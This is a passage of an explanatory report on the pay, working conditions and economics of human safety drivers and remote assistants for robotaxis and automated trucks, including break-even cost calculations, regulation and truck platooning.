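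Tesla pays 10% to 15% more for afternoon and night shifts, while Wealth Recruitment pays 7.5% more on weekday nights and 10% more at weekends. Wealth Recruitment's overnight shift runs from 11:45 pm to 8:15 am, when drivers are most likely to be sleepy, so they probably supervise the vehicle less well during these higher-paid hours.

### Why the job pays what it does

The simplest explanation is that most adults can apply. A safety driver in a car usually needs only a clean record and an ordinary licence held for three years. Truck drivers need a commercial licence, and many attend a driving school for three to six months to get one.

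The pay difference between cars and trucks supports this explanation. Safety drivers are typically advertised $25 an hour in cars and $37 in trucks, a difference of $12. Ordinary truck drivers already earn about $8 an hour more than employed taxi drivers, so roughly two-thirds of the difference exists without automation. The low pay in Dubai also suggests that employers consider what local drivers will accept. At 22 eight-hour days a month, WeRide pays about $5 to $8 an hour there for much the same responsibility as in Austin.

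Licence requirements can't fully explain safety drivers' pay, because shuttle drivers often need only an ordinary licence too and earn a quarter less. Employers of safety drivers are more selective. Royalty asks for five years of professional driving, which can include ride-hailing or delivery work. One Atlanta employer on ZipRecruiter wanted people who could troubleshoot computers and type 45 words a minute.

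Another explanation is that the work is light but carries heavy responsibility. This is hard to test, because light work should lower pay and responsibility should raise it, so almost any wage would fit. Kodiak's rates offer limited evidence. The company pays $37 an hour for local work to drivers who help develop its trucks, and *Safety Driver, Commercial* gives the same rate for those who deliver freight for customers. If drivers intervene more often during development, Kodiak does not appear to pay them more for it.

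Employers seem to enforce responsibility mainly through how they assess drivers. The Chinese companies that Chu and colleagues studied commonly assessed drivers on mileage, hours and accidents, with accidents counting most. Waabi tells its drivers that it will not judge them by how often they take over, but that failing to take over when they should will count against them. Its annual performance bonus could reflect this assessment, but a driver who has simply prevented crashes may have few visible results to point to.

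Everyone expects the job to end, but the truck companies show no sign of paying more for that reason. In principle they should, since a worker who may be unemployed in six months has reason to ask for more now. Aurora's six-month assignment starts at $31, the same as Waabi's job, which has no stated end date, and Aurora's top rate is lower. Three companies are too few to be sure, but the expected end of the job explains the short contracts better than it explains the wage.

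### Do employers pay extra for boredom and legal risk?

Economists call extra pay for bad working conditions a compensating wage differential. In theory, if two jobs differ only in that one is more unpleasant, dangerous or insecure, the worse job must pay more, or nobody would take it. Adam Smith made this argument in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he explained differences in pay partly by how disagreeable a job is, how steady the work is, and how much trust it involves.

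A safety driver's job seems to deserve extra pay for all these reasons. But the theory predicts that employers will pay only enough to attract the last worker they need, not enough to compensate the average worker for boredom. If enough applicants don't mind sitting still, or like being near new technology, the extra pay could be close to zero even if most people would hate the work. Chu and colleagues found that enthusiasm for automated driving was one of the main reasons people took the job.

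Workers also can't ask to be paid for a risk they don't know about. Royalty and Trucking People both promise "cutting-edge" technology, but neither warns applicants that they could be personally liable for a crash.

Kodiak provides the best pay comparisons because it pays different rates for similar work from the same base near Dallas. The jobs require the same licence and at least three years' experience.

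| Kodiak job | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Controlling trucks remotely at low speed | $34 |
| Supervising a truck on local routes | $37 |
| Supervising a truck on long-distance routes | $60 |

The extra $23 for long-distance work looks like a compensating differential, probably for being away from home. Some of it could also be for monotony, since long motorway runs are more monotonous than local ones, and these figures can't separate the two. The remote job, described in Kodiak's *Safety Driver*, pays $3 less than the local one. That could be because a person at a desk can't be hurt in a crash, but the remote drivers also work four days a week instead of five and do different tasks.

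None of these comparisons isolates the effect of boredom on pay. The ideal test would be to compare the rates one employer pays for driving a vehicle manually and for supervising it on the same route. Waabi's drivers do both within a single pay range, and Avride's *Safety Driver* job combines both at $52,000 a year. Neither company offers a separate premium for supervising, though each may have set its overall rate higher to allow for it.

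Safety drivers' pay might include a premium for legal risk that is too small to detect. Suppose a driver has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a prosecution that would cost them $500,000 in lost earnings and legal fees. Both numbers are invented, and the probability is deliberately high. The expected loss is $500 a year, or 24 cents an hour. Cautious people would want more than that to accept the risk, but even several times as much would be hard to detect within the $5 range that Trucking People offers for a single morning shift.

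The higher pay in trucks is not good evidence of a differential either. Long-haul drivers can be away for days or weeks, while Kodiak's $37 job is local, with newer vehicles and two days off a week. If the theory explained the whole difference in pay, these better conditions should make the job pay less than ordinary trucking, unless drivers find supervising very unpleasant. The companies are more likely paying for experience and a clean record. Some of the extra pay may still be for boredom and legal risk, but the data do not show that any of it is.

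### A steady job with an uncertain future

The safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed valued security more than pay. One said the job did not pay very well but covered his needs, and that insurance and a housing fund made it much better than driving for the ride-hailing platform DiDi. Li, the Wuhan driver, likewise said his income was more stable and that he was free once he clocked out.

Many drivers had hoped to learn about the technology but found that the job taught them little. "You can't learn anything just by staring at this car every day," one told Chu and colleagues. When drivers did learn something, it was often from engineers who shared a car with them. One engineer, too busy to do everything himself, taught a driver enough coding to help adjust the software during tests. Three drivers wanted to become hardware engineers, but only seven of the 26 drivers had a degree.

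They also worried that they would lose their jobs as the technology improved. One wanted it to improve fast enough to make the work easier, but not so much that the job disappeared. Others expected companies to push out older drivers first. But Wang Juan, who joined Baidu's service in her forties and became a team leader, told Sixth Tone that she had met no discrimination there.

Safety drivers find it hard to predict when their job will end. A man supervising an automated bus in Shenzhen doubted that it could run commercially within five to ten years, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes Sun Jian, a former driving instructor who joined the robotaxi company Pony.ai in 2021. He thought then that fully driverless cars were at least seven or eight years away. By the end of 2022, Pony.ai had permission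 to test without a driver. Sun moved to an office to assist cars remotely, and he now leads a team.

Not every safety driver can follow him into remote work unless fleets grow. With a safety driver in each car, 600 robotaxis need at least 600 drivers. Goldman Sachs, cited by Wong, estimates that there are currently six vehicles for each remote worker, so the same fleet would need 100 workers. It expects 26 vehicles per worker by 2035, which would reduce that number to about 23. But Goldman also expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to roughly six million in 2035. On those figures, the number of remote workers would rise from about 1,200 to about 230,000.

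Former safety drivers may have little advantage in getting these jobs. Pony.ai hires remote staff directly, including one woman who had studied art, and much of the work is now calming passengers and reminding them to fasten seat belts. Driving experience counts for more at Kodiak, whose remote drivers need a commercial licence. According to Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), automated trucking will also create jobs for technicians, inspectors and fleet managers. Torc has an interest in saying this because it develops automated trucks. Some of these jobs would require retraining.

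Others could go back to ordinary driving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers to grow by 12% between 2025 and 2035. It attributes much of this growth to demand for ride-hailing, a business that robotaxi companies are trying to take over.

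## When is a safety driver worth the wage?

A robotaxi with a safety driver needs as many people as an ordinary taxi, and its operator also has to pay for sensors and computers. In the United States, safety drivers in cars usually earn $20 to $30 an hour. A company that keeps them once it has paying customers must therefore be getting some benefit other than saved labour.

### What the employer gets

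The most obvious benefit is fewer crashes, which a company can weigh against the wage mile by mile.

Safety drivers also produce test data, because each takeover shows engineers an error. These data become more expensive as the car improves. If a driver costs about $3 a mile, a realistic figure for city streets, finding a fault that appears every 100 miles costs $300 in wages, and finding one that appears every 10,000 miles costs $30,000. The expense can still be worthwhile, since engineers are unlikely to think of the rarest faults themselves.

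Uber and Wayve need safety drivers in London because their licences require them. At $25 an hour plus 30% for overheads, staffing their 15 cars for 16 hours a day would cost about $2.8 million a year, a modest price for entering a large city. Waymo had 3,500 vehicles in June 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), and staffing them the same way would cost about $660 million a year. The wage bill grows with every car, but permission and test data are worth about the same whatever the fleet's size, so safety drivers make most sense in small fleets.

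A person in the car can also lift a suitcase or calm a frightened passenger. Companies have found other ways to provide much of this help. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research at George Washington University which found that automation splits a taxi driver's work among several jobs, including remote assistance, roadside help and cleaning. One person in these jobs can serve many cars.

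Public trust is the hardest benefit to price. Some passengers may feel safer with a person at the wheel, and a business partner may insist on one, as the truck maker Paccar did with Aurora.

### The cost of a mile

The cost of a safety driver per mile is

*w*(1 + *o*) / (*v* × *s*)

where *w* is the hourly wage, *o* is overheads as a share of the wage, *v* is the vehicle's average speed in service and *s* is the share of paid time it spends in service. With a wage of $25, overheads of 30%, a speed of 15 mph and a share of 70%, the employer pays $32.50 an hour for 10.5 miles of driving, or about $3.10 a mile.

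These inputs are illustrative. The wage is close to what agencies advertise, but the share of time in service varies widely. One San Francisco agency specified four to eight hours of driving in an eight-and-a-half-hour shift, or 47% to 94% of the shift. The next table changes one or more inputs at a time. Its last column is explained below.

| Example | Wage | Speed | Share in service | Cost per mile | Break-even: one would-be crash per |
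|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a city | $25 | 15 mph | 70% | $3.10 | 16,000 miles |
| Same, with less idle time | $25 | 15 mph | 90% | $2.41 | 21,000 miles |
| Car on a freeway | $25 | 50 mph | 70% | $0.93 | 54,000 miles |
| Truck, local rate at Kodiak | $37 | 55 mph | 70% | $1.25 | 40,000 miles |
| Truck, long-distance rate at Kodiak | $60 | 55 mph | 70% | $2.03 | 25,000 miles |

Speed matters most, because a driver supervises more than three times as many miles in an hour on a freeway as in a city.

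The cost per mile with a passenger is higher still. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo’s miles in California carry no passenger. If half of a robotaxi’s miles were empty, a driver who cost $3.10 a mile would cost $6.20 for each mile with a passenger.

A trucking company that keeps the driver loses driving time as well as paying the wage. American rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break, while a truck without a driver can keep going.

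### The break-even point for safety

A would-be crash is one that would happen if nobody took over. The safety benefit per mile is *r* × *p* × *L*, where *r* is the number of would-be crashes per mile, *p* is the chance that the driver prevents one and *L* is the average loss from a crash.

Suppose the driver prevents half of all would-be crashes and each would cost $100,000. The driver then saves an average of $50,000 per would-be crash. At $3.10 a mile, this saving exceeds the wage only if would-be crashes happen more often than about once every 16,000 miles. The prevention rate and crash cost are again illustrative. If the average crash cost were $20,000, the threshold would be about 3,200 miles, and if it were $1 million, about 160,000 miles.

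A driver at the 16,000-mile threshold would have to prevent a crash about once every nine months of full-time work. It is optimistic to assume the driver would prevent half of these crashes. On the Swedish test track, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle after only half an hour of supervision. As failures become rarer, the driver has less to do and is probably less likely to catch each one. The next table uses invented figures for how fast this likelihood falls.

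| One would-be crash per | Hours of driving between them at 15 mph | Benefit per mile if the chance stays at 50% | Benefit per mile if the chance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 67 | $50 | $80 (80% chance) |
| 10,000 miles | 670 | $5 | $6 (60%) |
| 100,000 miles | 6,700 | $0.50 | $0.35 (35%) |
| 1,000,000 miles | 67,000 | $0.05 | $0.02 (20%) |

Supporting the driver better raises the threshold only a little. If breaks and monitoring added 20% to the cost of a driver and raised the chance of catching an error from 50% to 70%, the threshold would move from 16,000 to about 19,000 miles. The spending would be worthwhile, but a small further improvement in the software would cancel the gain.

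A fair calculation also subtracts the cost of crashes that safety drivers cause, such as the rear-end collision in Mountain View after a precautionary takeover. If an unnecessary takeover led to a $100,000 crash once every 200,000 miles, those crashes would cost 50 cents a mile. That is more than the driver saves in the third row of the table if the chance of a catch has fallen, so the driver would make the car less safe and would be a net loss even without a wage.

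In Google's early records, test drivers prevented about one collision every 33,000 miles, judging by simulations of what would have happened without them. At $3.10 a mile in wages and overheads, each prevented collision cost roughly $100,000. Many low-speed collisions cost far less than that, so the drivers may not have paid for themselves through safety alone. Google was also paying for data and for the right to test.

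The break-even point can also be checked without guessing the loss from a single crash. The US road safety regulator put the harm from American crashes in 2019, including lost quality of life, at about $1.4 trillion. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so human driving caused about 42 cents of harm per mile. A safety driver who costs $3.10 a mile and prevents half the harm breaks even only if the car on its own would cause $6.20 of harm per mile, about 15 times the human average. City crashes differ from the national mix, but probably not by enough to account for such a large difference.

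Removing the safety driver could therefore make financial sense for a company even when the car is still much more dangerous than one driven by an ordinary motorist. That is a good reason not to use the wage calculation to judge whether a car is safe enough.

### Who bears the loss

The calculation so far includes every loss from a crash, whoever suffers it, but a company counts only the losses it expects to pay for. It may settle a claim for less than the victim lost, and it doesn't pay for most of the delay to other traffic or for the damage to public trust in its competitors.

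Suppose a company bears $40,000 of the $100,000 loss. For the company, the driver stops being worth the wage once would-be crashes are rarer than one every 6,500 miles. For society, the threshold is still one every 16,000 miles. At rates between the two, the company saves money by removing the driver, even though the driver is still worth the wage to society.

A crash can also cost the company more than it costs the victims. Uber closed its Tempe operation after one death. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. If a company expects the average crash to cost it another $200,000 in lost business, its threshold rises to about 39,000 miles, and it will keep drivers for longer than the victims' losses alone would justify.

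A large, well-known robotaxi company probably has more to lose in this way than a small haulier that uses another company's software. A company running out of money also has less reason to worry about a crash that may happen after it closes.

### One remote worker, many vehicles

A safety driver has to stay with one vehicle even when it needs no help. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) argued that this is inefficient and that companies should move people into a shared remote centre, where each could help whichever vehicle needed it. It concluded that the technology of the time was good enough for remote centres to need far fewer staff.

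The economics looked much worse in an early cost analysis, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020). A working version published the year before, described in The Drive's *MIT paper tackles the challenging economics of autonomous taxis*, estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile. Owning and running a conventional car costs 52 cents a mile, according to Gardner Business Media's *Study*.

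Remote oversight was one of the largest costs in the model. It came to $211,662 a year, or about $24 for every hour of the year, roughly the cost of keeping one person on duty around the clock. Savings from sharing costs levelled off at about ten taxis. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), Nunes and Hernandez concluded that robotaxis could match the cost of an older private car only if companies paid remote operators well below the minimum wage.

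Companies now spread that cost over many more vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress (2026).

The table shows what different ratios would cost if each remote worker cost $32.50 an hour and somebody was always on duty.

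| Vehicles per person on duty | Staff cost per vehicle per year |
|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to a driver in the car at all hours) | $285,000 |
| 3 (the former Chinese ratio) | $95,000 |
| 10 | $28,500 |
| 20 | $14,200 |
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | $6,600 |

Going from one vehicle per person to ten saves $256,000 per vehicle, but going from ten to 43 saves only another $22,000. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, likewise found that companies reach economies of scale quickly, but that costs rise sharply when each worker covers few vehicles. In their model, which drew on 27 interviews and observations of working services, robotaxis were cheaper to run than traditional taxis. Nunes and Hernandez compared robotaxis with private cars, which have no paid driver, so the two findings don't conflict.

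Waymo's ratio is based on the whole fleet, including parked cars, but only the assistants on duty. Covering one seat around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so Waymo probably has about ten vehicles for each remote assistant on its payroll. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap between Waymo's ratio and Goldman Sachs's estimate of six vehicles per remote worker.

Cost per mile is a better measure. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, and keeping 70 remote assistants on duty at all hours takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At $32.50 an hour, remote assistance would cost just under 10 cents a mile, compared with $3.10 for a safety driver. Remote assistance may cost less than this because about half the assistants are in the Philippines.

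Remote assistants cost 10 cents a mile, but they don't do a safety driver's job. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about them. Waymo wrote that its assistants do not watch the cars and are not there to prevent collisions. A car sends a request, an assistant answers within seconds, and the car's software can accept or reject the answer. Often the car has solved the problem before the assistant replies.

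Remote staff can take over a safety driver's job of helping a car that is stranded or can't handle a situation, but nobody takes over the constant monitoring. Remote staff who wait for a car to request help can't catch a failure that triggers no request. A company can therefore replace safety drivers with remote staff only when its software needs no constant supervision.

Some companies let remote staff do more than advise. Tesla says in its letter that its remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and never exceed 10 mph. They can therefore move a car out of a junction, but they can't take over to avoid a crash at normal speed.

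Remote staff could in principle watch continuously and brake when necessary. They would find it as hard to stay attentive as a safety driver does, and they would see the road late. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, before remote staff have begun to react.

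Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Senator Markey's office reports that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. One case does not show how often this safeguard fails, and none of the seven companies would say how often remote staff intervene. In March 2026, Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

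### When too many vehicles call at once

A remote centre needs fewer people than a fleet with safety drivers because vehicles rarely need help at the same moment. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Noah Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would need five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. The estimate is only a rough guide, because a disengagement by a test driver is not the same as a request for remote help.

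*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives a way to calculate how often nobody is free. It considers automated cars joining a highway, each of which needs a remote supervisor as it merges. If all the supervisors are busy, the car goes unsupervised. Let *k* be the number of supervisors and *a* the average number of cars that would be receiving help if there were always enough staff. The share of cars that find nobody free is

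(*a*ᵏ/*k*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵏ/*k*!)

If each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour, an average of five vehicles in a fleet of 300 need help at any moment. With seven people on duty, about the same ratio as Waymo's, 12% of requests come when everyone is busy. If the fleet and the staff both grow tenfold, to 3,000 vehicles and 70 people, the share drops to about 0.14%. Large fleets can therefore assign more vehicles to each person and still answer more reliably. A small company would need more staff per vehicle to provide the same service.

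A company can also reduce the number of moments that need a person. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) counts a merge as critical only if another vehicle could reach the merging point at about the same time. It then looks for the smallest staff needed for a chosen level of reliability. This approach works for risks a company can predict from a map and traffic data, but a vehicle can detect a phantom obstacle or overlook a cyclist anywhere.

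The formula assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a flood, power cut or software fault can leave many needing help at once. Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so an average of about 11.5 million vehicles are on the road at any moment. If all of them were automated and each needed five minutes of help at the same time, Goodall's 19,072 operators would take about 50 hours to help them all, even if every operator were working.

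Nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026). If each had carried a safety driver with working controls, each driver could have started moving their car right away.

Companies prepare for such surges mostly by making sure vehicles can wait safely. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if nobody answers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Both approaches protect the people in the vehicle but do less for an ambulance stuck behind a row of stationary cars, where a driver in every vehicle would still be valuable. But paying those drivers all year to cover a few bad days is hard to justify when a company could keep extra staff on call.

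### Where companies have removed the driver

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 cities. It still uses safety drivers to prepare for new cities, where their work is mainly testing.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. At $3.10 a mile, safety drivers would have cost about $390 million over that distance. Ordinary driving causes 42 cents of harm a mile. If Waymo's cars reduced every kind of harm by 90%, even a perfect safety driver could have saved only about four cents a mile. Waymo calculated the reduction itself, but its figure would have to be very wrong for a safety driver to be worth the cost.

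Tesla moved later and has released less evidence. In January 2026 it announced that it was removing the monitors from its robotaxis in Austin. In March it told Markey that its Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, although every car had a monitor in it then. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

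Tesla's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By then, most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area were running without monitors, in six cities in Texas and Florida.

A million miles is enough to tell whether monitors would be worth their wages. A fleet exactly at the threshold of one would-be crash per 16,000 miles would have about 60 in a million miles, so Tesla should know whether its cars do better or worse than that. Outsiders can't check, because Tesla has not published detailed safety data for these trips. Comparing the cars with human drivers on fatal crashes would take far more than a million miles, because such crashes happen less than once in 50 million miles of ordinary American driving.

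Removing the driver does not guarantee a profit. According to Caixin Global, Pony.ai expects to break even only when it has 40,000 to 50,000 vehicles, and it had 1,446 in late March 2026. But the wage matters even in China, where it is much lower. Pony.ai's next car is due to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000). If two drivers each earned 300 yuan a shift, the top of the range a Wuhan driver described, staffing the car every day would cost 219,000 yuan a year, almost the price of the car.

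Aurora started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later, Paccar, which had built the trucks, asked it to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora said that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts and that safety did not require the observer. If so, Aurora was paying the observer's wage to keep Paccar as a partner rather than to prevent crashes. Transport Topics' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones* (2025) reported that Aurora had three trucks in the service by the end of June.

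Aurora got around the request by switching to tractors from another manufacturer, International. It launched these second-generation trucks in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora planned to use them on ten driverless routes. *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that the company aimed to have 200 of them by the end of the year, and that a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride along.

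Paccar is still keeping drivers in its autonomous trucks. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July that it had "no plans to take the driver out at this point", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). The exception is a fleet of Paccar's Peterbilt trucks that runs Kodiak's software with nobody on board, on private roads in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico. A crash there puts fewer members of the public at risk, so a safety driver is less valuable.

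Other truck developers are close behind Aurora. Volvo's automated trucking business plans to begin driverless runs in early 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Kodiak said in September that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston route without the observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). These runs are encouraging but limited evidence, because the route is only about 240 miles long. A truck that would crash once every 40,000 miles if nobody intervened, the break-even rate for a local driver in the earlier table, would still complete more than 99% of such runs without needing anyone.

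### Should the law require a human on board?

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents many American truck drivers, has campaigned for laws that would keep a trained person in heavy automated trucks. California's legislature passed two such bills, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023 and 2024. The state's 2026 rules moved further away from such a requirement, and truck testing went ahead despite the Teamsters' lawsuit (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

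Whether a robotaxi in California needs a human monitor depends on the company's permits. Tesla still needs one in its Bay Area cars, while Waymo completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September. Driverless trucks already run on Texas highways. The federal government has also become more permissive. Salvador reports that in July 2026 it allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so a person on board could not drive them.

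Unions have a reasonable case on safety because companies don't bear all the losses from a crash, so they can remove drivers too early. Regulators and the public also have trouble checking these decisions while companies withhold data on how often their vehicles need help. The unions' concern about jobs is realistic too. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, although the remaining jobs would tend to pay more.

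Companies can reply that a law requiring a person on board would not ensure that the person pays attention. When failures are very rare, that person may catch few of them and will sometimes cause a crash by intervening. The wage would also raise fares and freight rates, which would keep more people in ordinary cars. If driverless cars are safer than ordinary ones, as Waymo's record suggests, the law could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Cost already holds robotaxis back. Salvador cites the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than conventional ride-hailing in the United States and China.

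The case for requiring a human safety driver is strong when a system is unproven and weak once it has a good record over many millions of miles. A permanent requirement ignores this difference, and if it is meant to protect jobs, it also keeps people in work that many find dull and that exposes them to blame. Supporters can fairly answer that a dull job is better than none and that retraining often doesn't lead to another job.

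Governments can require a remote operator instead of a safety driver. By July 2019, five states besides California had done so for vehicles with no driver on board, according to Daw and colleagues. Remote operators help stranded passengers and emergency crews at a much lower cost, but those who wait for a call won't prevent a sudden crash.

California's requirement for a human on board is temporary, and meeting it costs little for a company developing this technology. At the rates in the earlier table, supervising the 50,000 miles required before driverless testing would cost about $155,000 for cars, and supervising the 500,000 miles required for heavy trucks would cost about $625,000.

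The distance for cars is also a short test of safety. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a would-be crash, a regulator could be 95% confident only that it has fewer than one every 17,000 miles. By coincidence, that is close to the rate at which a safety driver stops being worth the wage in the city example. A car with that rate would still be far more dangerous than an ordinary motorist. For trucks, 500,000 miles without a would-be crash would rule out, with the same confidence, a rate higher than one every 167,000 miles. To show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, a company needs either many more supervised miles or other evidence, such as simulations and closed-course tests.

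## What does the driver of the lead truck do in a platoon?

The lead driver in a platoon does much the same job as any truck driver, but the trucks behind copy the lead truck's speed, and in some systems its steering, over a radio link. Those trucks may carry working drivers, resting drivers or nobody, so a trucking company that can't yet do without drivers may be able to share one among several trucks.

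### How the trucks stay together

Adaptive cruise control uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, so it can react only after that vehicle has begun to slow down. In a platoon, the lead truck also sends a radio signal when it brakes, and the trucks behind brake almost immediately, so they can drive much closer together. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes the first trial of truck platoons on British roads, in which three trucks drove 0.8 seconds apart, or 19 metres at 53 mph, compared with the two seconds recommended by the Highway Code.

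If two trucks brake equally hard, the second must start braking within the time gap between them to avoid a collision. Test drivers in California's early records took 1.14 seconds on average to react. At a gap of 0.8 seconds, a driver who took that long would hit the trailer in front if the lead truck braked to a stop. The following driver is therefore a poor backup if the automatic braking fails.

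Trucks rarely brake equally hard, because their loads differ. At 53 mph, a truck that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 47 metres, and one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 56 metres. That 9-metre difference alone would use up about half of a 19-metre gap. The HelmUK trucks carried software that adjusted the gap to each truck's weight.

Drivers can join or leave a platoon on the move. Janssen, Zwijnenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Truck Platooning*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, expected them to do this by pressing a button. To join, a truck has to catch up with the one ahead, which uses extra fuel. To leave, it drops back until the gap is safe for a human driver. In HelmUK, the drivers had to break up the platoon at nine out of ten junctions because cars joining the motorway could come into conflict with the closely spaced trucks.

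Cars cutting in also break up platoons, because the truck behind has to drop back and later speed up again. Jiang and Shahbakhti found in *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* that cut-ins rose from 1.6 an hour with a three-second gap to five an hour with a five-second gap. Short gaps discourage cut-ins but make each one more dangerous. HelmUK's radar could detect a car cutting in, but National Highways says a commercial system would still need to detect motorcycles reliably.

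### Three ways to staff a platoon

| | Working driver in every truck | Resting driver in the second truck | Nobody in the following trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | Lead driver in front; behind, either the driver or the system | Lead driver in front, system behind | Lead driver in front, systems behind |
| Who watches the road | Every driver | Lead driver and the second truck's system | Lead driver and the following trucks' systems |
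| Whose hours count as work | Every driver's | Lead driver's; the resting driver's status is uncertain | Lead driver's |
| Who is most exposed to boredom | Following drivers | Lead driver, as on any long drive | Lead driver, especially if the lead truck is partly automated |

American rules count all time at the controls of a moving truck as driving. A following driver who sits at the wheel therefore uses up the 11-hour limit as fast as the lead driver does, even if the truck does all the steering and braking.

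The rules are less clear about whether a driver could rest in the second truck. American rules let a driver rest in a truck's sleeper berth while a colleague drives, but they were not written for a platoon in which nobody is at the wheel of the second truck. If regulators accepted the automation in place of the colleague, two drivers could take turns of 11 hours and keep both trucks moving for 22 hours a day. But if the second driver had to stay in the seat, ready to take over, those hours would count as driving, and taking turns would no longer keep the trucks moving for longer.

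European Union rules are stricter, normally limiting driving to nine hours a day and requiring a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A driver may take that break in a moving truck if a colleague is driving it, but sleep in a truck counts as daily rest only when the truck is stationary. Janssen and colleagues imagined a driver sleeping in the second truck from Rotterdam to Paris and then swapping places with the lead driver, but that sleep would not count as daily rest under the present rules. They named the need to change these rules as one of the greatest threats to their timetable.

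With nobody in the following trucks, the limit on driving hours applies only to the lead driver, but the whole platoon has to stop when that driver's hours run out. A company could deal with this by having a fresh lead driver waiting at a depot along the route.

### Which driver has the duller job?

The lead driver steers and judges the traffic as usual, which should protect against passive fatigue. The job also takes more planning, because the driver has to find room for the whole platoon before changing lanes and can't see much of what is happening around the last truck. Five 17-metre trucks with 15-metre gaps form a line 145 metres long, which takes about six and a half seconds to pass a given point at 50 mph. Janssen and colleagues limited their proposal to two trucks partly because a longer platoon would make it hard for cars to enter or leave the motorway.

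A lead driver's mistake can endanger every truck in the platoon. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, argue that a professional driver at the front is the best way to deal with situations that automation handles badly, such as winter roads. They also examined 53 major truck crashes in North America and attributed 31 of them mainly to the truck's driver, for reasons such as fatigue, speeding or poor judgement. They present this as a case for automation, but it is also a reason for caution about putting one person in charge of several trucks. If the lead driver goes too fast on ice, the other trucks will too, unless their own software prevents it.

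Some lead drivers may not be very active either. The Chinese company KargoBot uses lead trucks with level 2 automation, according to SMM's *KargoBot sets up innovation R&D headquarters in Ordos, Inner Mongolia*. On an open motorway, the driver of such a truck may supervise the steering rather than steer. That driver would find it as hard to stay attentive as a safety driver does, and more trucks would depend on their attention.

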